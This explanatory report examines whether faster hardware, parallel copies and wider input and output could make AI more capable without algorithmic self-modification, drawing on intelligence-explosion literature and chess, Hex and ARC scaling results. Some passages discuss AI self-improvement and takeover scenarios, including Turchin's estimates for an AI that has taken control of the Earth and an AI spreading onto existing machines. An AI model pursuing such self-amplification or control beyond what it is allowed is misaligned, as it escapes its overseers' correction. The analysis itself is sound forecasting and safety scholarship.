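# Hardware substitution and wider input and output as routes to more capable AI

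## What hardware substitution and wider input and output mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a program, a machine that runs it, and channels that bring data in and carry actions out. Engineers can improve each of these separately. *Hardware substitution* means running the same program on a faster, larger or different machine. *Input/output (I/O) expansion* means widening what a system can take in or act on, for example with a sharper camera, a search engine or a robot arm, without changing its learned program. Both differ from *algorithmic self-modification*, in which an AI system changes its own algorithms or code, or designs better ones for its successor.

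A company with enough money can plan when to buy chips or connect a database, but a better algorithm depends on a person or machine thinking of it. How quickly AI could improve therefore depends on how much of the improvement needs new ideas. That share is hard for forecasters to estimate from past progress, because most upgrades change the hardware, the input and output channels, and the program together.

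### How present systems work

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are called *weights*; *parameters* is a slightly broader term for all the values a network learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes *training* as showing the network a vast number of examples and using a learning algorithm to adjust the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a later stage tunes the result for particular uses. *Inference* is the process of running the trained model to answer a question. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so "the same program" means the same weights combined by the same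 code, whatever machine runs them.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are often short words or parts of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US congressional commission, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". The model computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. Its *context window* is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Material outside the window can affect the answer only if the weights already encode it.

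Engineers measure computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that its larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 100 billion FLOP of *inference compute* per token, plus the extra work of looking back over a long text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) approximates *training compute*, the total number of operations used to train a model, as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, this gives about 10^25 FLOP for the first training stage.

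Besides doing arithmetic, the machine must hold the weights in memory, along with a running record of the text so far (the "KV cache"), which grows as the text does. *Memory bandwidth* is how many bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. When bandwidth is low, the arithmetic units sit idle, which is why AI chips have expensive stacked memory close to the processor.

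A *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, manages its context and carries out its actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "scaffolding" and similarly distinguishes a model from a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components to a model such as GPT-5.

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an example from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), each year's innovations halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so effective compute doubles every 12 months even if the hardware stays the same. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 300,000 from raw compute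 and a factor of 25 from algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, expresses the algorithmic part as effective FLOP per physical FLOP and sets it to 1 for 2025.

The product is convenient, but it can mislead because it treats the algorithmic multiplier as the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the multiplier depends on scale. An earlier study had estimated ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000, but the later paper's figure could be as low as 20 for training runs as small as 10^16 FLOP. Some algorithms help only on big machines, and in those cases the gain can't be cleanly divided between hardware and algorithms.

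### One model, three changes

DeepSeek-V3.2, the predecessor of V4, can illustrate all three routes. Suppose a laboratory moves its weights to a chip with twice the memory bandwidth and twice the arithmetic speed. Apart from small rounding differences, the model gives the same answers in roughly half the time. The model has learned nothing new, but the system is more capable because it can finish jobs that used to overrun a deadline.

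Now suppose the laboratory keeps the old chip and connects the same weights to a search engine. The model is no faster, and each answer may take more computation because the chip has to process the retrieved pages in the context window. But the system can now answer questions about events after its training ended. The new information is held only in the context window and is lost when the window is cleared.

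DeepSeek redesigned the algorithm in V4. In the standard design, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. V4 compresses the stored record of earlier text, and some of its layers read only selected parts of the compressed record. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 would need, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. Counting FLOP alone, the saving at this length is equivalent to using a machine nearly four times as large.

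Unlike the chip and the search engine, the redesign required DeepSeek to train a new model. DeepSeek also changed several other things, including the connections between layers and the method for adjusting the weights, so V4's better test scores can't be credited to the new handling of long texts alone. DeepSeek presents the redesign as the work of its engineers, so it counts as ordinary algorithmic progress. If V3.2 had worked out the new design itself, it would be algorithmic self-modification.

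### Four things more hardware can buy

*Serial speed* is how fast one running copy of a system completes steps that must happen in order. Language models generate tokens in order because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must fetch the active weights from memory again for every step, so faster memory shortens the wait between tokens even when the chip has unused arithmetic capacity.

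A buyer can also use new machines to run *parallel copies*, several instances of the same system working at the same time. A thousand copies can read a thousand papers in the time one copy takes to read one. They help much less with a proof in which each line depends on the one before.

A model can also use more computation per question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps use more inference compute. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters. The company reports that with a larger thinking budget, it does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks but still trails on tests of knowledge. Extra thinking seems to make up for size on some tasks but not others, as one would expect if facts have to be in the weights already. Higher serial speed allows more reasoning in the same time. In ten minutes, a model can generate 60,000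 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second, or 120,000 at 200.

Finally, developers can use hardware for a larger training run, with more parameters, more data or both. Brundage (2015) was referring to this in *Modeling Progress in AI* when he wrote that faster hardware can improve how well a given algorithm performs, as well as how fast it runs. Faster processors had let researchers train bigger networks on bigger data sets in a reasonable time, and the bigger networks solved harder tasks.

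Increasing serial speed, running more parallel copies and using more computation per question all leave the trained program unchanged, so this report counts them as hardware substitution in the strict sense. A larger training run is different because it uses the same learning algorithm but produces a new model with new weights. Evidence from training runs shows what hardware can do for a fixed training recipe, but not that an existing model improves when it moves to a bigger machine. Arguments about AI that "just gets more compute" often conflate these two claims.

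Brundage also pointed out that more hardware can help indirectly, because researchers can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. This benefit comes as new software. When AI systems do part of the research, it belongs with feedback loops, in which better AI helps produce the next improvement in AI.

### Clean and mixed gains

A gain is *clean* if only the machine or the channel changed, and *mixed* if software changed as well, though these labels are awkward to apply.

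*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* mentions vendor libraries and compilers that make the same chip carry out the same calculations faster. New chips usually arrive with newly tuned libraries, so a published speed-up from one generation to the next often combines hardware and software gains, even when the model is identical. Number formats also make it hard to isolate the hardware's contribution. DeepSeek trained V4 to tolerate storing many of its weights in only four bits each. On existing chips, the relevant operations have the same peak speed as their eight-bit equivalents, but DeepSeek says future hardware could in theory make them a third more efficient. The gain from moving V4 to such a chip would appear to come from the hardware alone, but it would also depend on how the model was trained.

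A new harness is software, so it is a mixed case. Giving a model a longer document through its existing interface changes only the channel. But a harness that splits a task into parts, keeps notes and retries failed steps also contains ideas about how to solve problems, which somebody had to come up with. The weights may be the same in both cases, so unchanged weights don't show that only the channel changed.

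Tools are the most troublesome case because developers now train models to use search engines, code interpreters and other tools. V4's training, for example, included a specialist model for such "agent" work. Switching a search tool on and off while holding the weights and harness constant gives a clean comparison, but the size of the gain depends partly on the earlier training. A model without that training might do little with the same tool. Similarly, raising the budget for long reasoning gives a clean comparison, but the model first had to learn to use that budget. A clean comparison between two set-ups therefore doesn't imply that any other model would benefit equally.

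### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between self-improvement and changes to hardware or input and output channels goes back to a remark by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His 2015 paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification changes code without improving it, as when a computer virus disguises itself. Self-improvement tunes a program but keeps its basic algorithm. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to get better at improving itself, and is the process behind I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

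Yampolskiy observed in 2015 that more memory, higher sensor resolution, a faster processor or greater network bandwidth will improve almost any system. But such a system "doesn't become better at improving itself", so the gain does not count as recursive. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory, not just buy more of the existing type. He repeated the passage in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), in answer to the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had argued that speed alone does not bring intelligence.

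That sentence lists memory and processors alongside sensors and network access, so it covers both hardware substitution and I/O expansion. Yampolskiy calls the scaling "linear" but gives no measurements, and his argument does not depend on it being linear. He also makes two distinctions that can classify the same case differently. The first is between hardware, which speeds a system up, and novel algorithms, which he thinks are necessary for improving the ability to improve. The second is between buying and engineering. An AI that designed better memory would count as a hardware improvement under the first distinction and as recursive improvement under the second. Changing code does not guarantee a runaway process either. His example is an optimising compiler applied to its own source code, which might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing.

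In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018), Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, called more or better hardware the simplest way for an AI to improve itself, and divided such improvements into four kinds. He gave figures as multiples of what he called "optimization power", and labelled those in his summary table "guestimates". The figures are of historical interest and are not measurements.

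| Kind of hardware improvement | Gain guessed in the text | Gain guessed in the summary table | Limits he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster serial computation | 2–5 times at most, early on | 3, later 100 | Heat; the minimum energy that computation requires |
| More hardware, running in parallel | Perhaps 100–1,000 times or more | 1,000 to millions, later billions | Connecting the machines and dividing the work |
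| Specialised accelerator chips | 100–1,000 times | 100 | At least a month's manufacturing delay; money and access to chip factories |
| New type of electronic component | None given | 100 | Open only to an AI already well ahead of human civilisation |

The later values in the table apply to an AI that has already taken control of the Earth. Even excluding those values, the text and the table differ on additional hardware by up to a factor of several thousand, which suggests how rough the guesses are. Turchin organized the list by what happens to the machine, so it leaves out time spent on a problem. Elsewhere in the paper, he considered the hypothesis that a weaker intelligence could match a stronger one on many practical tasks by taking more steps.

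Turchin's larger claim was that small gains could combine into a very large one. If each of about 30 levels and sublevels of improvement, including hardware, learning and code, contributed a doubling, the total gain would be 2^30, or more than a billion, even without recursion. This holds only if the gains multiply. As evidence that they can, Turchin cited a set of published results on computer chess in which the separate effects of more processing cores and faster processors multiplied, although playing strength rises ever more slowly as cores are added. Chess programs devote nearly all their computation to a single kind of search, so these results are weak evidence for 30 independent doublings in a general system.

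## The theoretical argument that faster machines are smarter machines

Yampolskiy argued that better hardware does not make a system better at improving itself. It could still make the system far more capable, and the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel made this case in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), a defence of Good's prediction. They start from an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, that is good enough to work in an AI laboratory and understand its own design. They consider only what would follow if somebody built such a machine, and leave aside whether anyone can.

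### The clock-speed argument

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a thinking system can improve by running faster or by using better mechanisms of thought, which they call greater "depth of thought". They expect depth to be harder to increase, and perhaps subject to limits that nobody yet understands. Speeding up hardware is more mundane, and engineers have done it for decades. They count either gain as an increase in intelligence, because even ordinary human thinking would achieve more if it ran a thousand times faster.

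This gives them a fallback if the AGI's software turns out to be too complicated for the AGI to improve, because the machine could instead develop faster hardware to run it on. They write H for the intelligence of one human and set the threshold for an explosion at roughly 100H to 1,000H, measured by how quickly the machine produces new knowledge and inventions. A thousandfold increase in clock speed would therefore be enough by itself. At that speed, an AGI would do about two years and nine months of thinking in a day, and they imagine it going from school physics to the theory of relativity in that time. They set no deadline for reaching 1,000H, and would count it as an explosion of sorts even if it took a century.

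The fallback is less independent than it looks, because developing faster hardware is itself research, and Loosemore and Goertzel accept that the AGI would need a laboratory in which some experiments might be slow. They also assume that hardware will keep getting faster with or without AGI. For serial speed, this was already doubtful when they wrote. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that new chip factories had barely increased serial speed since 2004. Chips kept improving mainly by doing more things at once, which helps a mind only if its thinking can be divided into parallel parts.

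The futurist Peter Bishop attacked a different premise in a commentary printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter in a 2012 book. He pointed out that people do not understand the design of their own minds, and that an AGI built as a neural network might not understand its own either. That is a problem for an AGI trying to rewrite its software, but it matters much less for the hardware route, because an engineer can move a neural network to a faster chip without knowing why it gives its answers.

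### Sandberg's seven bottlenecks

In January 2011, after a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates. Loosemore and Goertzel organised their essay around these candidates and answered all of them.

| Possible bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
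| Economic growth rate | A working AGI would attract money even in a stagnant economy |
| Availability of investment | Companies and rival governments would compete to fund it |
| Gathering information by experiment | More and better researchers would find quicker methods |
| Software complexity | The AGI could move to faster hardware instead |
| Hardware demands | If the first AGI needs a supercomputer, the shortage of machines slows only the early stages |
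| Bandwidth | Research divides into separate problems, and signals inside one machine have room to speed up |
| Light-speed delay | The same room exists before delays matter |

Their reply on bandwidth distinguishes traffic between AGIs from traffic inside one. They don't see the first as a problem, because so much research can be done separately. They take the second more seriously. If every item in an AGI's working memory had to connect to every other, 10 items would need 45 links and 100 items would need 4,950, so enlarging the memory could soon overload the wiring. They concede that this might restrict depth of thought. But they think clock speed could rise by several orders of magnitude first, because electronics can signal much faster than neurons, and a brain-like machine whose parts signalled at the speed of neurons would exchange packets of information only about once a millisecond.

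Loosemore and Goertzel use the same step to answer the worry that light-speed delay would prevent a thousandfold speed-up, which they call a conservative estimate for replacing the brain's chemical signalling with silicon and copper. Delay could prevent it only if the brain were up against two limits at once, one from its chemistry and one from the speed of light. They find that coincidence implausible, since evolution never produced a silicon version for comparison. Figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* support their claim about component speeds. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, about 2.5 million times slower than light.

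This argument holds for a human-level machine whose parts run at neuron speed, but AI developers are not building one. Their systems already run on silicon, so the switch from neurons to chips will have happened before the first AGI starts work.

Faster components also don't necessarily make a machine think faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. Suppose an AGI needs 10^16 operations to do what a person does in a second of thinking, and its computer supplies 10^16 per second. It then thinks at human speed, even though its circuits cycle ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, because a limited number of processors must do the work of some 100 billion neurons. To think a thousand times faster, this AGI would need 10^19 operations per second, all devoted to one copy. Its parts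 would have to exchange data a thousand times as often, and if the machine were physically larger, the data would also have further to travel.

How much faster the first AGI can become depends on how close to its limits it starts. Yudkowsky considered a slow AI that already uses a large fraction of the world's computing power. He found this case hard to analyse because he expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms, but he could not call it implausible. Present language models are a less extreme case, since memory bandwidth already limits their serial speed. Loosemore and Goertzel had expected AI to reach that limit only after several orders of magnitude of improvement.

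### The fast-thinking dog

The best-known objection to the clock-speed argument comes from *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), though Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, took speed very seriously. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed "weak superhumanity". He then asked of a dog's mind, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?", to explain why strong superhumanity would require more than a faster human-equivalent mind.

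In *Genius dogs*, a post to another email list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if somebody sped it up enough, and whether a dog's would. He observed that any person of normal intelligence, given enough scrap paper, could act as a universal Turing machine, carrying out by hand any calculation that a computer can. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that a fast enough human could therefore match any intellect. Someone who can't grasp linear algebra could, with unlimited time and patience, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann on a paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. The useful thinking would come from the new program on the tape, which somebody would have had to supply.

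Walsh (2016) argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that intelligence depends on much besides speed. A faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, and human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training. Walsh doubted that raising the clock speed could replace everything else, though he credited faster computers with letting AI researchers learn from larger data sets, and learn more quickly.

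The dog comparison does not answer Loosemore and Goertzel, because they begin with a machine that can already do what people do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counts brain emulation, a computer copy of a working human brain, as a case against Walsh. Such a copy would have human abilities from the start, so speeding it up would not be like speeding up a dog. The comparison is a better objection to the claims that extra speed can raise a system from below human level to human level, and that a fast human-level system could do everything a better kind of mind could. Some problems may be beyond people however fast they think, as chess is beyond dogs.

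Yampolskiy replied to Walsh that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster thinker would get a higher score. This is true when a person runs out of time before reaching questions they could answer. If someone needs two minutes for each of 40 questions and has an hour, doubling their speed raises the number they finish from 30 to all 40. But if they have no idea how to answer ten of the questions, the extra time helps little with those. The reply therefore rebuts Walsh's bare claim that speed can't raise measured intelligence, but not the point of the dog example, that speed doesn't supply a missing ability.

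Yampolskiy also questioned whether the dog lacks the ability. Animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic, people whom teachers had considered hopeless have learned complex tasks through longer training, and some people with most of their brain missing have near-normal abilities. Perhaps a dog with thousands of years of training would play decent chess. He wrote that the argument is speculation until someone can try it with an accurate digital dog. That applies to both sides. But learning would have changed his trained dog, so it is closer to a new training run than to the same program on a faster machine.

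His other example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech. He argued that it could do so if it were made fast enough. This case differs from that of a dog playing chess because a speech-recognition method already exists and the chip just runs it too slowly. Nobody knows of a method that would let a dog play chess if the dog were only faster.

### Speeding up the thinker, the world or both

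Hutter, an AI theorist, asked what changes when computing power grows. He imagined an agent that observes and acts on an environment, then considered speeding up the agent and the environment separately.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to work in a simulated factory, and its owners move the whole simulation to a computer twice as fast. The robot sees the same things and takes the same actions in the same order, so it can't detect the change through its interactions with the factory, but its owners get their results in half the time. Hutter applied this reasoning to an entire virtual society. An outside observer would see a speed explosion, but the inhabitants would notice no difference in themselves. If they could look out at the physical world, they would see it slow down.

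If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer between observations. Hutter expects its decisions to be better reasoned and to seem more intelligent to someone watching from the environment. But the agent gets less information for each unit of its own thinking time, and there may be a limit to what it can work out from a small amount of data. If only the environment speeds up, which Hutter compares to having colleagues who start answering promptly, the agent gets more information for each action. Its decisions are then better informed, as long as it has enough computing power to process that information.

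The two cases correspond roughly to faster hardware and wider input. How much each helps depends on whether the system starts out shorter of information or of time to use it, since increasing only one may leave the system short of the other.

It is still unclear whether a faster system should be called smarter. Hutter asked whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same outputs for the same inputs. He found no clear boundary between speed and intelligence, partly because many AI programs use "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. A faster machine can therefore give a better answer by the same deadline. With unlimited computing power, such algorithms reach the best possible answer on some simple search and planning problems, but on more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, they tend to level off below it.

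Performance can also have a ceiling. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is easy to find, and no amount of speed improves on it. Chess can also be played perfectly, by searching every line of play to the end of the game. That search is far beyond any practical computer, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter argues that once two agents reach a ceiling, they can differ only in speed and in the information they have.

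Hutter thinks intelligence in general may work this way. He and Shane Legg had proposed a measure that scores an agent between zero and one by its average performance across all possible environments, weighted towards simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer can run. Nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. If people were already near the top, speed and information would be almost the only advantages left for machines, and the clock-speed argument would cover most of what matters. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it out. His reason, which is close to Vinge's, is that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster.

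### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named these kinds of advantage. A *speed superintelligence* can do all that a human intellect can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing one. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Given a human-level program, faster hardware could produce a speed superintelligence, and enough parallel copies might produce a collective one. A quality superintelligence needs a different program, or at least a newly trained one.

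Bostrom also argued that each form could eventually develop the technology to create the others. If so, a human-level system whose only advantage was speed might gain other advantages by using its extra time to look for better algorithms. This argument assumes that people would find those algorithms too, given enough time. The further gain would also not come from hardware substitution alone, because the better algorithms would be new software.

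Yudkowsky assessed the returns on speed, population and brain size separately. He argued that speed is valuable because it increases "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. Inventors could not develop the jet plane and the internal combustion engine at the same time, because one built on the other. Neurons fire roughly 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve no more than about 100 neural steps in sequence, however many neurons take part. A processor from 2013 could run through about 10^14 programmed events in a day, while he estimated that a nonstop 150,000-year conversation would contain only about 10^12 successive statements.

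Even so, he did not expect hardware speed to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. As a teenager he had asked what would happen if computing speed kept doubling every two years of research time while computers did the research. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the infinite series would finish in four years. By 2013 he thought this calculation had little practical importance. He expected better algorithms to bring larger returns, and he thought an AI would spread onto existing machines rather than wait years for new ones. He also wrote that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences. He still thought very fast machine thinking was likely to arrive eventually.

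Yudkowsky's evidence on population comes from a chess match. In 1999, world champion Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played much better than its best individual members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, the team had about 10^18 synapses and Kasparov had 10^14. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the comparison considerably. The match is also weak evidence about AI copies, since all of them could start with the strongest player's skill and might share their analysis more fully than people can in speech. Hutter noted that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he saw no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

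A larger brain is the nearest natural counterpart to a larger computer. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better neural algorithms. He reasons that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. Among living people, brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease may explain part of that correlation. Some people have brains 25% larger than others without being superintelligent.

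Yudkowsky drew a more favourable conclusion about hardware from the growth of our ancestors' brains. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so if our ancestors had had little to gain from extra thinking, a more efficient neural algorithm should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. The growth therefore suggests that better algorithms made additional tissue more valuable. The same may be true of computers, with each improvement in software making additional chips more valuable. Yudkowsky even allowed that an AI design might start improving itself rapidly only because somebody ran it on a hundred thousand times as much hardware. He could not put a probability on this, and said that size was a kind of investment he knew relatively little about. The fossil record can't show how much hardware alone contributes, because it covers one lineage in which brain size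 and design changed together.

### If hardware and data become harder to obtain

An AI that depended on hardware and data for its growth might also grow slowly. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued for this using a model from Bostrom's book. In that model, the rate at which intelligence *I* rises equals the effort put into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom called *recalcitrance*:

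dI/dt = O / R

Let the effort be O = aI + b, where *aI* is the system's own contribution and *b* is that of outside researchers. If the resistance R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall considers the case where resistance also rises with intelligence, so that R = cI + d. As *I* becomes large, the growth rate approaches a/c, so intelligence rises by nearly the same amount each year instead of exploding.

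To find out which case is more realistic, Benthall examined prediction, which almost any goal requires. In Bayesian statistics, a reasoner starts with a prior, meaning the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it as data arrive. Benthall considered four ways such a reasoner might improve. It could calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior by definition comes before it has learned anything. It could also use better data, and he found no upper bound on that improvement, but the data must come from outside the system. He concluded that such a system would soon stop benefiting from rewriting its own code and would mainly need more hardware and better data.

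So far the argument almost favours Loosemore and Goertzel, since it makes hardware and input the routes that matter most. Benthall's pessimism comes from one further premise, that finding and acquiring more of either gets harder as the system becomes more intelligent. He calls this condition plausible but does not demonstrate it, and he says his argument is not decisive. If an AI could keep buying chips and data at a steady price, R would stay constant in his equation and growth would be exponential.

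Growth also depends on how steeply *R* rises with *I*. If *R* grows in proportion to the square root of *I*, for example, intelligence eventually grows with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth but still accelerates. The acceleration disappears only when *R* rises at least in proportion to *I*. Even then, steady growth could be fast, because *a*/*c* could be large. Benthall's model can show that growth has stopped accelerating, but without measurements of *a* and *c* it can't show how capable the system will be after ten years.

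### How much extra steps can buy

Speed helps when a problem can be solved by running more steps of a method the system already has. How much it helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the problem's difficulty. A program that can read and summarise one paper can summarise a thousand in the same time on a machine a thousand times as fast. A chess program that examines every possible move gains much less. If each position allows 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much computation, so a thousandfold speed-up lets the program look only about two moves further ahead. Walsh extends the point to problems whose difficulty grows even faster, and to undecidable problems, which no computer can solve in general at any speed.

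A thousandfold speed-up therefore amounts to Loosemore and Goertzel's 1,000H only if scientific discovery is more like reading papers than like exhaustive chess search. Yudkowsky took the fossil record as evidence against the most pessimistic view, on which every modest gain in ability needs exponentially more hardware, because human intelligence evolved without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size. But much of that gain in intelligence came from better neural algorithms. To measure what computing power contributes on its own, researchers have to keep a program fixed and change only the amount of computing it gets.

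## Experiments that give the same program more computing power

Board games provide the cleanest tests, because a game program can play a slowed-down copy of itself and the result is easy to score. The usual measure of strength is the *Elo rating*. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

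### Chess on slower machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke estimated how well a modern chess program would have played on old computers. "Hardware overhang" means that machines are already powerful enough for some task but the available programs use them poorly. Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, and simulated slower hardware by reducing the number of positions it could examine. From about 10,000 games against slowed copies of itself and against older engines, Hippke estimated that Stockfish would play at Garry Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, on a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994. By comparison, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

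Hippke repeated the experiment more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish with 90 seconds for 40 moves played Stockfish with 45 seconds, and further matches halved the time again and again. A machine half as fast examines half as many positions in a given time, so halving the time simulates halving the speed. Grouping the 12 halvings in fours shows how the value of speed changes:

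| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 down to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 down to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 down to 1,903 | 225 |

Stockfish plays like a good club player at the bottom of this range and far better than any human at the top, and speed alone accounts for the difference. Speeding it up about a thousandfold, the figure Loosemore and Goertzel used, raises its rating from 2,439 to 3,302 Elo, and the faster version would score about 99% against the slower one. Stockfish gains more from the speed-up than an exhaustive search would because it stops searching unpromising lines early.

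The last doubling adds only 14 Elo points, an expected score of 52%. Hippke measured it over 100 games, too few to measure such a small difference reliably, but the three doublings below it also add little, at 20, 28 and 35 points. Chess programmers often quote a gain of 70 points per doubling. Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at about one million positions per move, and another engine, Houdini 3, only above four million. The point at which more speed stops helping much therefore depends on the program as well as the game.

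The simulated machines kept a modern amount of memory, which gave Stockfish an advantage it would not have had on real old machines. But engineers could probably have tuned Stockfish to play better on an old processor. When Hippke switched from general processor ratings to benchmarks of Stockfish on old chips, the estimated date at which home computers could have run it at Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach 3,000 Elo.

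### Search and training in Hex

The chess experiments show the effect of giving a finished program more computing power. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) also measured the effect of more computing power during training, and how far computing during training and computing during play can replace each other. Jones used the game Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. The programs were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a search explores where they lead. The network learns by playing against itself.

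Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. In the range where extra training helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a similar pattern in the games Connect Four and Pentago. All these gains required new networks.

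To test a fixed program, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied only the size of the search during play, from 1 position to 512. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed some of the data, confirms that training had always used a search of 64 positions, so any change in strength came only from search during play. As the search grew, each snapshot's rating rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

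Jones compared snapshots and found that a network with ten times as much training could match a less-trained one using about one-fifteenth as much search on each move. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggested that this was because training has to prepare a network for every position it might meet, whereas a search only has to deal with the position on the board.

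The trade-off between training and inference compute is less favourable for language models. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to make up for it. In the same analysis, models with more training scored higher at every level of inference compute. Extra computation at run time can make up for a smaller training run, but it has to be repeated for every question.

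### Language models that think for longer

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 drew wide attention to thinking time with its results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that o3 scored 75.7% at a cost within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute (quoted in Willison, 2024). The gain was about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the full increase roughly halved o3's errors.

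Comparisons between different systems can make spending look more effective than this. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) fitted a line to ten systems on the same puzzles and found that scores rose about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. The more expensive systems may also have had better models or methods, so the slope does not predict how much any one system would gain from a larger budget. The survey concluded that reaching 100% by spending more would be prohibitively expensive. A few months later, a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

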